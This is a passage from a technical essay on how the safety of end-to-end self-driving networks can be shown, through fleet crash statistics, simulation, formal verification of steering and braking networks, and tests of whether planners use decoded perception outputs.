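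End-to-end developers could also build two channels, such as two networks with different sensors, each able to stop the car. In the company slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that one network trained on all the sensors makes poor use of them. Their toy model has three sensors, each wrong with probability ε, and two of them are much easier to learn from than the third. Separate networks with a majority vote reach an error of order ε², while joint training stays at ε for a very long time. The model shows a weakness of joint training, but because it assumes independent errors, it does not show how much a vote would help with real sensors. A checker that rejects bad paths could also supply a second factor in the product, under the same condition on c.

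### What fleets can show in late 2026

Developers can avoid most of this argument by driving the distance. Waymo's cars covered 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records for human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts for which streets its cars use and, in the all-injury figures, for unreported human crashes. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates, except for the expected deaths, which apply the German rate to the same distance.

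| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Can the data show an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | Yes |
| Crash in which an airbag opened | about 440 | about 80 | Yes |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | Yes |
| Death | about 1.7 | Not reported separately | No |

Even if nobody had died in 437 million kilometres, that could be chance, because a fleet as dangerous as average German traffic would drive that far without a death about 17% of the time. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the total grew by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, the fleet would pass 750 million kilometres, the distance needed if nobody has died, in mid-2027. With one death it would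 need until late 2028, and showing that it is ten times safer would take more than 20 years.

An independent study supports the claim about injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind a person would normally report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A fleet's average is therefore a poor guide to its crash rate in a city it has only just entered,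 and Waymo's comparison does not cover motorways or heavy snow.

Critics also dispute the human benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing Waymo's cars with average traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's study with the insurer Swiss Re, over 25 million miles, partly addresses this objection. It compared Waymo's cars with human-driven models from 2018 to 2021 and still found 90% fewer injury claims. Koopman, also in Infobae, objects that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

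These results are not yet evidence for pure end-to-end driving, because Waymo's system contains readable objects and a layer that checks each path. They do show that the method works without inspecting the system's internals. The calculation would be the same for a single network if a company drove one that far without supervision and published the mileage. Other companies do not have to disclose comparable mileage, and the IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because Waymo volunteers the figure. Tesla's kilometres in the Netherlands cannot substitute for this data because they were supervised.

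### After a software update

Waymo drove the 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software. It pools them on the grounds that smaller portions would have less statistical power, and it points out that recent miles dominate the total. Researchers who study emergency braking similarly pool data from different manufacturers. Pooling is a fair way to measure what the fleet has done for road safety, but it doesn't separately measure the safety of the latest version, which is the one passengers ride with now.

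At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, a version that stays on the road for four weeks covers 16 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 60 crashes with injuries and 3.4 with serious injuries or deaths. If the version has no serious crashes, that is just enough to show at 95% confidence that it has a lower rate of them than human drivers. Within a month, the fleet can therefore catch a release that is as bad as an average driver. It can also usually detect a doubling of injury crashes, from about 11 to 21. But if an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number would rise only from 0.2 to 0.4, and nobody would notice. The problem of telling ε from 2ε recurs with every release.

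Engineers would like to use some of the evidence from earlier software versions when they assess a new one. Bayesian statistics lets them do this by treating the old record as a starting belief that new miles revise. Betschinske and colleagues warn that small software changes can greatly alter behaviour, and that no standard method exists for deciding how much the old record should count. Waymo instead requires every new configuration to pass a set of tests before release. Fleet mileage is then evidence that the release process works, while the evidence that a particular version is safe comes from the tests, many of which run in simulation.

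### What simulation adds

Simulation reduces the testing effort by skipping the hours in which nothing happens. ISO 21448 allows engineers to calculate the rate of a hazard as the rate of the situation that triggers it times the probability that the car then fails. In the pedestrian example, directly testing for a rate of 10⁻⁸ collisions an hour takes 300 million hours. At one encounter every ten hours, that is 30 million encounters, which a simulator can run one after another. The trigger is a situation on the road, so this method works for end-to-end systems as well as modular ones. Engineers can estimate how often the trigger occurs from fleet recordings. If the two estimates each have 97.5% confidence, the result has at least 95% confidence.

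Importance sampling reduces the amount of testing further. Engineers simulate dangerous encounters far more often than they occur, then give those results a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out very late, and the car hits one in 1,000 of those and nobody else. Natural sampling produces a collision every 10 million encounters on average. If half the simulated pedestrians step out late, a collision occurs about every 2,000 runs. Each collision has a weight of 1/5,000, because late steps are 5,000 times more common in the simulator than on the road, so the estimated collision rate is still 10⁻⁷ per encounter. Observing a hundred collisions takes about 200,000 runs instead of a billion.

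However, the engineers have to know in advance where the danger is. If the car also hits one ordinary pedestrian in 10 million, perhaps because of the pattern on a coat, 200,000 runs will almost certainly miss this failure, and the estimate will be half the true rate. The simulated images must also affect the network as real ones would. Ghalan and colleagues tried a mathematical model of fog that looked quite similar to their simulator's fog, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to the model's fog. Betschinske and colleagues, whose research the supplier Continental funded, reviewed ten ways of shortening road tests, including virtual driving, and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

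Simulation can provide some evidence about deaths before a system has driven enough miles to measure its fatality rate. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Because these are all crashes that human drivers had, the result shows which of their errors the software does not repeat, but it excludes crashes that only a machine would cause, such as one caused by the network failing to detect a pedestrian in plain daylight.

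## Formal verification from pixels to steering

A simulator can run millions of encounters, but each run tests only one combination of fog, light and pedestrian walking speed. In formal verification, an engineer describes a set of inputs mathematically, and a program computes a guarantee that holds for every input in the set, including those never encountered on the road or in simulation.

The engineer has to supply both a set of inputs and the condition on the output that must be proved for all of them. An example is "For every image in this set, the steering stays within 0.0120 of its clear-weather value." Without the set, the claim would cover every possible array of pixels. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest for verification programs that uses one standard file format for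 the network and another for the specification. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks.

### A proof about a stop sign

Engineers can prove that a vehicle controller is safe if it works from a few known quantities, such as positions and speeds. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite proofs for adaptive cruise control, the European Train Control System and aircraft collision avoidance. Their own teaching example is a car approaching a stop sign. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

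2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

Here m − x is the distance to the sign, v the speed, b the braking rate, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. The rule leaves enough room to accelerate until the next decision and then stop. A car at 13.9 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² and decide ten times a second may accelerate only if the sign is at least 18 metres away. A theorem prover can check that a car obeying this rule never passes the sign from any starting speed and distance at which it could still stop.

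The proof takes the sign's position m as given. Fulton and colleagues point out that a real car has to find m in its camera images. In a modular stack, the perception interface supplies m with a margin for error, and the assume-guarantee rule combines the planner's proof with whatever evidence exists about perception. An end-to-end system has no m to put into the formula, so engineers have to state the output condition in terms of the steering command or the planned path.

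### Bound propagation on a tiny network

Bound propagation is a common way to verify a neural network. A verification program uses the trained weights to carry a range of inputs through the layers and compute a range that must contain the output. Most of the work goes into ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.

Take an invented network with one input, the strength s of the fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (thick). It has two units:

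a = ReLU(2s)  
b = ReLU(2s − 1)

Its output is d = a − 2b, the amount by which fog shifts the steering, and the car can tolerate a shift of 1.2. Tests in clear air and in thick fog both give d = 0. At s = 0.5, however, a is 1 and b is 0, so d is 1. The worst case lies between the two tests, and three increasingly careful calculations can bound it:

1. Intervals. Over the full range of s, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so d lies between −2 and 2. This is too loose because it combines the largest a with the smallest b, which occur at different values of s.
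2. Straight lines. The unit b bends at s = 0.5, but it always lies between the lines 0 and s. Since a = 2s, d is at most 2s − 0 and at least 2s − 2s, which puts it between 0 and 2.
3. Splitting. For s up to 0.5, b is 0 and d = 2s. Above 0.5, b is 2s − 1 and d = 2 − 2s. In both halves d lies between 0 and 1.

The third calculation proves that the shift stays below 1.2 at every strength of fog. The computed range can be wider than the true one but never narrower, so a computed range inside the tolerance proves that the true range is inside it too. A computed range that extends outside the tolerance is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe or the calculation may be too coarse. A verifier that stopped after the second calculation would reject this network, although it is safe.

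### From a lane to a steering tolerance

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues at Western Michigan University used this method on networks that steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car had one front camera, and a separate controller held its speed at 20 mph (8.94 m/s).

They derived the output condition from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car, with its mirrors, 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. If the front wheels point Δδ away from where they should, the car turns away from its lane at a rate of vΔδ/L, where L is the wheelbase of 3.005 metres. After T seconds it has drifted sideways by

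y = v²T²Δδ / 2L.

Setting y to 0.668 metres and T to 1.85 seconds gives a steering tolerance of 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance in its units is 0.0120. T is how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T on one road, from the point at which simulated laps began to fail.

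The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. By the same formula, a car could tolerate an error of only 0.0050 at 50 km/h, and only 0.0010, or 0.07 degrees at the wheels, at 31 m/s, the speed in the York lane-centring study.

For the input set, they rendered the road twice from the same camera position, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or under a low sun. They then blended the two images:

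x(s) = x_clear + s (x_degraded − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1.

The blend reduces the problem to one unknown number per position, although the smaller networks take 84 × 28 colour pixels, or 7,056 values. Most verification research instead lets every pixel vary by a small amount around a real image, but a range wide enough to include a night scene would also include images that no camera could record. The blend needs a simulator, because real recordings of the same street in two kinds of weather also differ in viewpoint and content. Ghalan and colleagues dropped rain because CARLA renders it partly at random.

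A verifiable network has to be small, so the researchers first trained a larger network to drive and then trained small ones to imitate it. For each road, they trained one small network in clear weather and another in all four conditions. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU units. The networks for the second road, an urban arterial with tighter bends, needed larger images to drive it, so they have 50,944 and 101,888 units.

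About every 14 metres along the road, the program split s into 16 pieces and computed how far the weather could move the steering. It then averaged these deviations over the whole road, on the grounds that a jolt one way followed by a jolt the other way has little effect on the car's path. An earlier version judged each network by its worst single frame and rejected some that drove cleanly.

### Results on two roads

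Ghalan and colleagues also drove each network for three laps in each condition. The table gives the car's maximum distance from the lane centre (the limit is 0.67 metres), followed by the verifier's result.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.40 m, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Highway, all conditions | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
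| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Arterial, all conditions | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

Every highway verdict matched the driving. This is encouraging, but it is not an independent test because the value of T came from the same road. The match does not depend on the exact value of T, since every highway verdict holds over a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. On the arterial, which is the stricter test, four of the six verdicts matched.

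In the arterial results, the network trained only in clear weather had an average steering bias of 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 under a full-strength low sun, so a check of those two conditions alone would have certified it. Its bias was worst at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 under the low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases and that the verifier found them without driving.

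This explains the refusals but not the lane departures. The car left its lane on every lap, and the laps ran in fog and low sun at full strength, where the computed bias was within the tolerance. A bias at 41% fog cannot have caused those departures. Averaging over the whole road is a likelier explanation. The arterial has 133 positions, so an error of ten times the tolerance at one of them adds only 0.08 times the tolerance to the average, but if that error persisted, it would take the car out of its lane in 0.6 seconds.

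Nobody has yet driven at the intermediate strengths, which Ghalan and colleagues leave to future work. The fog result is also marginal, since shortening T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would bring the value of 1.01 within the tolerance. The low-sun result is much more robust.

The two mismatches are fog and night for the network trained in all conditions, which drove both cleanly. No single strength of either pushed it past the tolerance, but the verifier also allows the strength to change from one position to the next. It found patterns of changing fog and darkness that produce biases of 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance. Testing every combination of ten strengths at 133 positions would take 10¹³³ laps, while the calculation takes a few minutes on one GPU. The refusal for fog is reasonable because fog does come in patches, but the night pattern is less realistic because it requires the road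 to alternate between noon and midnight every 14 metres.

The verdicts are also a poor guide to how far the car strayed. The verifier certified the low-sun case, in which the car used its entire 0.67-metre margin, but refused to certify the night case, in which it strayed only 0.30 metres.

### What the steering certificate leaves out

The certificate limits how far the weather moves the steering from its clear-weather value, but that value may itself be wrong. A network that steers into the kerb in exactly the same way in clear weather and in fog has a deviation of zero. Ghalan and colleagues therefore first require each network to drive a clear lap. Checking clear-weather driving separately is reasonable for lane keeping. It would not be for avoiding pedestrians, because a network that does not respond to pedestrians in any weather would pass the deviation test, so the clear laps would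 have to include people in every position that matters.

The blended images are not known to resemble real weather. For example, if a fog leaves half of an object's contrast at 20 metres and 3% at 100 metres, a blend at s = 0.41 leaves 80% and 60%. Real fog thin enough to leave 80% at 20 metres would leave only about a third at 100 metres, so the blend shows the distant road too clearly. The images at both ends of the range are proper renders, but the verifier found its two new failures in the middle, where the images are blends.

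The study also includes no other traffic, and it excludes the two intersections on the arterial, where a conventional controller steered. The network did not control braking. To prove that a car stops for a pedestrian, engineers would need a set of images showing the pedestrian at known positions and a way to track the car as it approaches.

### Generators that draw the scene

Tracking the car's motion over time matters because each command changes what the camera records next. A closed-loop proof starts from a set of possible states, such as every distance from 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle. The verifier computes the images the camera could record, the commands the network could give and the states the car could reach a moment later, then repeats the cycle. If no reachable state is a collision, the car cannot collide from any starting state in the set.

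No known formula turns "stopped vehicle, 7 metres ahead" into pixels, so researchers train a second network, called a generator, to draw an image from a description of the scene, and use it in place of the camera. The generator has the same role as the simulator in the *CAMUS* formula, but it is small enough for a verifier to process.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses image generators to verify networks that map images directly to actions. Earlier generators also took random numbers, which varied the images but had no physical meaning, so a verifier had to allow for many images that the camera would never record. The University of Florida team removed the random numbers and generated each image from the physical state alone. They trained the generator to be most accurate in the parts of the image that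 affect the controller, and to produce images that lead the controller to the same action as the real ones.

In one task, emergency braking in CARLA, the car starts 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle at 6 to 6.4 m/s. It must not hit the vehicle but must be within 3.5 metres of it after two seconds. In 800 seconds of computing, the method proved or disproved the property for 44% of the starting conditions and left 55.55% undecided. On CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, it left 8.18% undecided. The image generator and controller together accounted for 67% to 78% of the excess width in the computed ranges, depending on the task, and the physics accounted for the rest.

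Geng and colleagues compared bounding methods and found that tighter bounds took longer to compute. On the braking task, interval arithmetic took 0.13 seconds per set of starting states. A fast straight-line method took 1.85 seconds but gave a range one third as wide. A fuller straight-line calculation cut that range by almost two thirds but took 98 seconds. Proofs of this kind need thousands of such calculations, so they chose the fast straight-line method.

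Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, worked on a larger braking problem at Stanford. The car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle at up to 30 m/s, and they divided these starting conditions into 10,000 cells. Their generator takes the scene's state and one further physical quantity, the height of the sun, so the proof covers every sun angle from the horizon to directly overhead. They compared their method with an earlier one by Cai, Fan and Bak:

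| Images and method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Both greyscale rows use an older generator with random inputs, and the colour row uses the new one. The verifier had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided colour cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole colour problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The unsafe cells are due more to physical limits than to the controller. Even at full braking, 7.93 m/s², a car could not stop in time from starting conditions equivalent to about 3,150 cells.

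### Where the named quantity went

The safety property in both braking studies concerns the distance to an obstacle, which an end-to-end system need not report. In these studies, distance is the generator's input, and the generator produces an image for each value. Engineers can require that the distance never reach zero because the equations of motion track it. The controller that Geng and colleagues verified does not output a distance and does not need to. The Stanford controller does, since one part estimates the distance before another decides how hard to brake. Defining the property this way is the best available answer to the claim that nobody can state a safety property for a network that maps images to actions.

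However, it replaces a requirement on perception with one on the generator. In a modular stack, engineers have to show that perception estimates a distance close to 7 metres from an image of a vehicle 7 metres away. A generator-based proof instead requires them to show that the generator, given a distance of 7 metres, produces an image close enough to what the camera would record. Both teams say their guarantees hold only for the loop that contains the generator.

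A proof needs a worst case, but the evidence that a generator is good enough consists of averages. The colour generator at Stanford scored 0.823 out of 1 for structural similarity on images it had not trained on. The Florida braking simulations with generated images differed from those with CARLA's images by an average of 4.45% of each variable's range. An engineer can allow for a half-metre error in a reported distance by stopping half a metre earlier, but no one has worked out what error in distance a similarity score of 0.823 corresponds to.

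A generator also leaves out everything that is not among its inputs. The Stanford generator learned from a single simulated town. It can vary the state and the sun, but not the weather, the type of obstacle or the colour of someone's coat. The Florida generator learned partly from the controller's reactions, so engineers who retrain the controller would have to retrain the generator, or at least check it again.

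For flat objects of known shape, the generator can be built without training. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) describes a stop sign as eight polygons and calculates every weight of the generator from the sign's geometry and the camera's focal length and resolution. The paper then uses the generator to train a network that estimates the camera's position relative to the sign, with a certified limit on the error. The limit holds as long as the sign is fully visible and the camera's black-and-white image differs from the generated one by no more than a set amount. This condition is much clearer than a similarity score. But a pedestrian is neither flat nor of fixed shape. The certified network is also a perception component with a named output, so the firmest of these guarantees about images applies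 to a part that a modular stack would have anyway.

### Perception contracts for modular systems

Perception contracts list the reports that count as close enough to each true state of the road. They need no generator, because engineers check them on data from the perception system itself. In the study by Miao and colleagues, the reports are the car's angle to the lane, its offset from the lane centre and its distance to the vehicle ahead.

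*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the method from lane keeping on a straight road to a landing aircraft and a drone flying through gates. Its algorithm uses data and the safety requirement to adjust the contract, and identifies the positions and conditions in which the aircraft can touch down safely. It can also find conditions in which the vision system may fail, such as a low sun. This is useful for setting an operational design domain (ODD), because an operator can check the height of the sun before a landing.

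The evidence about images is again the weak point. The method of Miao and colleagues is safe only if the learned set of possible states always contains the true one, but on test data it did so for only 91.2% of readings. Supporters of end-to-end driving can fairly say that modular stacks also rely on statistical evidence for their perception, even though they have proofs about their planners.

A modular stack lets engineers measure the unproved part in metres. By reading the logs, Miao and colleagues could trace their 12 remaining failures to states outside the learned set. A developer could respond by collecting more data from those conditions or widening the margin. By contrast, when a generator-based proof fails on the road, engineers have to find which difference between the generated image and the real one affected the network.

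End-to-end developers could also write contracts for steering instead of perception. For each true position in the lane, a contract would list the steering angles that keep the car in the lane. A simulator knows the true position, so engineers could check the network's command in each frame against the list. This would fix the main flaw in the steering certificate, which measures errors from whatever the network does in clear weather instead of from a safe action. For pedestrians, the contract would list the acceptable paths for each arrangement of people on the street. As with any test of the path, engineers would need a record of where the people were, and they could not tell from a failure what caused it.

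### How large a network anyone can verify

The networks in these proofs are small. The Florida controller, for example, has four layers and about 37,000 trained parameters. Verification quickly gets harder as networks grow. Ghalan and colleagues found that, among networks with the same number of units, adding depth instead of width made the computed ranges 2.3 to 3.7 times wider.

Akinwande and colleagues compared versions of the part of their controller that estimates distance, giving each about ten GPU-hours. A version built from image-processing layers, with 98,000 parameters, reached 120 proved cells. A version of similar size built from attention, the mechanism used in large language models, reached 55, and an attention version with 1.73 million parameters reached 10.

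Developers rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars, but vision-language-action models such as EMMA extend large language models, which usually have billions of parameters and rely on attention. Models of that size are about a thousand times as large as the 1.73-million-parameter version, for which verification proved roughly one cell per GPU-hour with a single stationary obstacle.

The images are also small, at 32 × 32 pixels in the Stanford system. In an image that size from a camera with a 90-degree view, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres ahead would cover a fifth of one pixel's width. A network could not be expected to detect the pedestrian, so a proof about the network would be useless at that distance.

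Developers could verify a small network and use it in the car, but it would probably drive less well than a large one. In fog on arterial roads, the large network strayed 0.47 to 0.51 metres from the lane centre, while the small network trained from it strayed up to 0.59 metres. At Stanford, the 98,000-parameter version misjudged distances by an average of 0.38 metres, and the 1.73-million-parameter version by 0.17 metres.

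## Perception outputs decoded from inside the network

Nobody can yet prove properties of the full mapping from pixels to path for a network with billions of parameters. Developers who want something they can check inside such a network usually propose the simpler approach of training it to output objects, maps or occupancy along with its path. They add a decoder, a small extra network that converts internal features into quantities such as a pedestrian's position in metres. Engineers can then compare those positions with the actual ones, as they would for the perception module of a modular stack. How much they can learn about the driving from this comparison depends on what the planner takes as input.

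### Three wirings

Let z be the features that the network computes from the camera images, and d the decoder, so that d(z) is the readable output. The planner π can receive them in three ways:

1. Side output: plan = π(z). The planner reads the features, and the decoder works beside it.
2. Mixed: plan = π(d(z), z). The planner reads the decoded output and the features.
3. Sole route: plan = π(d(z)). The planner reads only the decoded output.

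Suppose engineers have proved that d(z) always places a pedestrian within half a metre of her true position, and that π brakes in time for any reported position within half a metre of the truth. In the sole-route wiring, the assume-guarantee rule combines these into a proof that the car brakes in time.

In the other wirings, the proof about d(z) does not constrain the plan, because many values of z share the same d(z) and the planner can treat them differently. For example, z might consist of two numbers, the pedestrian's distance and an unnamed feature that emerged in training. The decoder returns the distance with zero error, but a side-output planner might brake only when the second number exceeds 0.5. If z is (25, 0.1), the decoder correctly outputs a distance of 25 metres and the car does not brake. A mixed planner that brakes only when the distance is below 25.5 metres and the second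 number exceeds 0.5 fails in the same way.

Engineers could recover part of the guarantee in a mixed design by limiting what the features can change. If the features can move the stopping point by at most one metre for any given decoded output, a planned gap of two metres will still be at least one metre. They would have to build in that limit, because ordinary training does not impose it.

The sole-route wiring has a cost too. Two streets with the same decoded output must get the same plan, even if only one of the pedestrians is looking at her phone. Every planner that reads d(z) also counts as a planner that reads z, since it could run the decoder itself. The best planner with access to z is therefore at least as good:

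min E[cost of π(z)] ≤ min E[cost of π(d(z))],

where each minimum covers all possible planners and E is the average over streets. The gap between the two sides is the information loss that the developers of end-to-end systems set out to avoid. Adding columns to the output narrows the gap, but each new column needs labels and a requirement of its own.

Joint training creates a further difficulty for the sole route. The training signal from the path flows back through d(z) and can change the reported numbers in whatever way improves the driving, even if they become less accurate. If a car tends to brake late, training could correct this by making the network report every pedestrian two metres too close. Developers can prevent this by heavily penalizing perception errors, or by freezing perception before they train the planner. Either choice weakens the influence of driving quality on perception,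 which was one of the main reasons for training the parts together.

### Where real designs fall

In an early proposal from General Motors' laboratory in Israel, *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019), Glassner, Gispan and colleagues suggested learning perception through an auxiliary loss, an error term used only in training. One branch of their network predicts the trajectory. Another predicts the car's angle to the road and its distances from nearby cars and lane markings. Both branches take the same features as input and neither uses the other's output, so perception is a side output. They chose this design because it let the network learn features that nobody had labelled and limited the amount of labelling needed.

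They also wrote that the extra task makes safety easier to enforce. Their full design includes a separate module to validate each trajectory, but they did not build it, so nothing could use the distances to stop the car. The network drove on a simulated highway for more than ten hours without a collision, which is evidence only for the trajectory branch.

UniAD's planner does not read the decoded boxes, so UniAD is not a sole-route design, even though its named stages follow one another. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the planning query, the learned vector that becomes the path, enters a module that attends to bird's-eye-view features, a learned map of the surroundings seen from above. The boxes are therefore a side output of the network on its own. A separate optimiser then moves the path's points away from ground that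 the network expects other road users to occupy. That occupancy prediction is a decoded output, so the complete system is mixed.

General Motors' compound AI is mixed as well, since its trajectory generator receives tracks, a map and embeddings. Agarwal adds that perception outputs can supply rewards and penalties in training, such as a penalty for crossing a road boundary. Waymo's December 2025 description also fits the mixed wiring, because its decoder receives both objects and embeddings. Tesla's description fits the side output, since Elluswamy called the readable outputs auxiliary. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published enough detail to rule out other connections.

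Some developers go further and remove the decoders from the finished car. PARA-Drive, a research network from 2024, trains its perception tasks in parallel with the planner and switches them off during driving, according to *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li and Cui, 2024).

### The dependence test

To run a dependence test, engineers take a recorded moment, replace the decoded output r with another value r′, leave everything else unchanged, and compare π(r′, z) with π(r, z). If the network reports a pedestrian at 40 metres and the engineers change this to 37, a planner that relies fully on the output should stop three metres earlier. If it stops only one metre earlier, the output has about a third of the influence it would have under full reliance. The path has to change in the right direction and by the right amount, because a changed path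 could be worse.

Editing a side output does not change the planned path, because no later part of the network uses that output. In a mixed design, where the planner uses both the decoded output and the internal features, engineers have to make the edit to learn its effect, and the result is harder to interpret. If they change the output to 37 metres while the features still encode a pedestrian at 40 metres, the planner receives a combination that never occurred in training and may respond to it oddly. Editing the image instead avoids the contradiction, but it changes the output and the features together. Engineers therefore also need to hold the output fixed and substitute features from another street with the same object list. If the path hardly changes, the planner depends little on information that bypasses the output.

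Most published experiments disturb features, not decoded outputs. They can show that a planner uses the features a box is decoded from, but not that the plan would change if the box did. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct of these tests. They used SparseDrive, a public network whose planner reads one feature vector for each of the 50 objects it detects with most confidence. For each of 4,016 objects in 81 recorded frames, they set only that object's vector to zero, reran the planner and measured how far the path moved. They used each object's decoded position, speed and class to judge whether it could physically affect the car.

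Removing an object that could affect the car moved SparseDrive's planned path by 4.6% on average, about 9.5 times as much as removing one that could not. The planner therefore depends much more on relevant objects than on irrelevant ones. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the path by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem because it compares the largest of about 40 values with an average. The test also measured only the size of the change, so it would not show whether the car slowed down when a pedestrian appeared, or whether it would still respond correctly if the decoder placed the pedestrian in the wrong lane.

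*PerceptDrive* (2026) describes a coarser test on a network with three specialised perception components. Masking the semantics component mainly lowered collision-avoidance scores. Masking geometry mainly affected staying on the road and in lane, and masking motion mainly affected progress and comfort. The planner evidently uses all three components, roughly as their designers intended.

A learned planner may not use a readable input it is given. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) froze a trained planner and had a separate vision-language model list facts about each scene, such as the colour of the light and the free distance ahead. They asked whether each fact was right, whether it changed the driving, and whether the change helped. They gave the facts to two learned components, one that ranked the planner's 32 candidate paths and the planner's own final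 stage, which was retrained to read them. The facts brought no detectable benefit in either case.

The same facts had more effect when a hand-written rule used them to reject paths that contradicted them. On a set of difficult scenes, the rule raised the driving score by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and it scored 3.5 points more with the right facts than with facts from another scene. But Jain and colleagues also changed the paths in the same frames without using any facts, and the rule's 2.0-point lead over that control could be chance. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the lead was 3.6 points and was unlikely to be chance. Facts about the scene can therefore improve the driving, but these components did not learn to use them.

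### Planners trained without perception labels

Li and Cui's planner, SSR, trains without a perception task, so it receives no labels for objects or lanes. It compresses its view of the street into 16 vectors and learns in training to predict its own future features. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, its paths lay 0.75 metres from the human driver's on average and its collision rate was 0.15%, compared with 1.03 metres and 0.31% for UniAD. In the CARLA simulator, a version of SSR scored 78.9 out of 100. VAD, a 2023 network similar to UniAD that trains on objects, maps and motion, scored 30.3.

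These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the labels, because the networks differ in many other ways. The nuScenes result is also weak evidence because the plan never moves the car there, and Guo and colleagues note that scores hardly change when a planner loses its perception input. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compiles a comparison in which a small network whose only input is the car's own motion has an error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.66 for UniAD. The CARLA result carries more weight, because there the plan controls the car and so affects what happens next.

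*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which the researchers trained the same planner with and without labels for objects and road layout. It scored 83.6 with the labels and 82.6 without them on a benchmark that rates planned paths out of 100. The labels also made the results steadier. When the researchers trained planners to match the features of various pretrained vision models, the choice of model changed the score of the planner with labels by 0.5 points, compared with 5.5 points for a planner without perception labels.

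Other results suggest that the type of label matters. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a planner trained only on detection and planning beat UniAD by 3.2 points and PARA-Drive by 2.6, although both also train on maps and occupancy. In *S2Planner* (2026), adding a bird's-eye-view decoder lowered the planner's score, but according to the paper, the decoder's size, the weight of its error term or chance could explain the drop. However, *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (2024) reports that planners without perception labels often represent the scene poorly, and tries to fix this by other means.

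Labels seem to add about a point when researchers change nothing else, and a planner can drive competitively without producing a readable position. Such a planner may still represent pedestrians in features that nobody has named. A good driving score is no evidence that a planner uses the boxes its decoder produces, since similar planners score nearly as well without boxes.

### Correct boxes and wrong paths

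The clearest evidence comes from crashes in which the decoder had detected the obstacle. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) tested UniAD and VAD on collision courses modelled on European crash-avoidance tests. It took 14 recorded drives, inserted a car that would collide with the test vehicle in about four seconds, and rendered new camera images as the vehicle moved. It ran each scenario 100 times with small variations.

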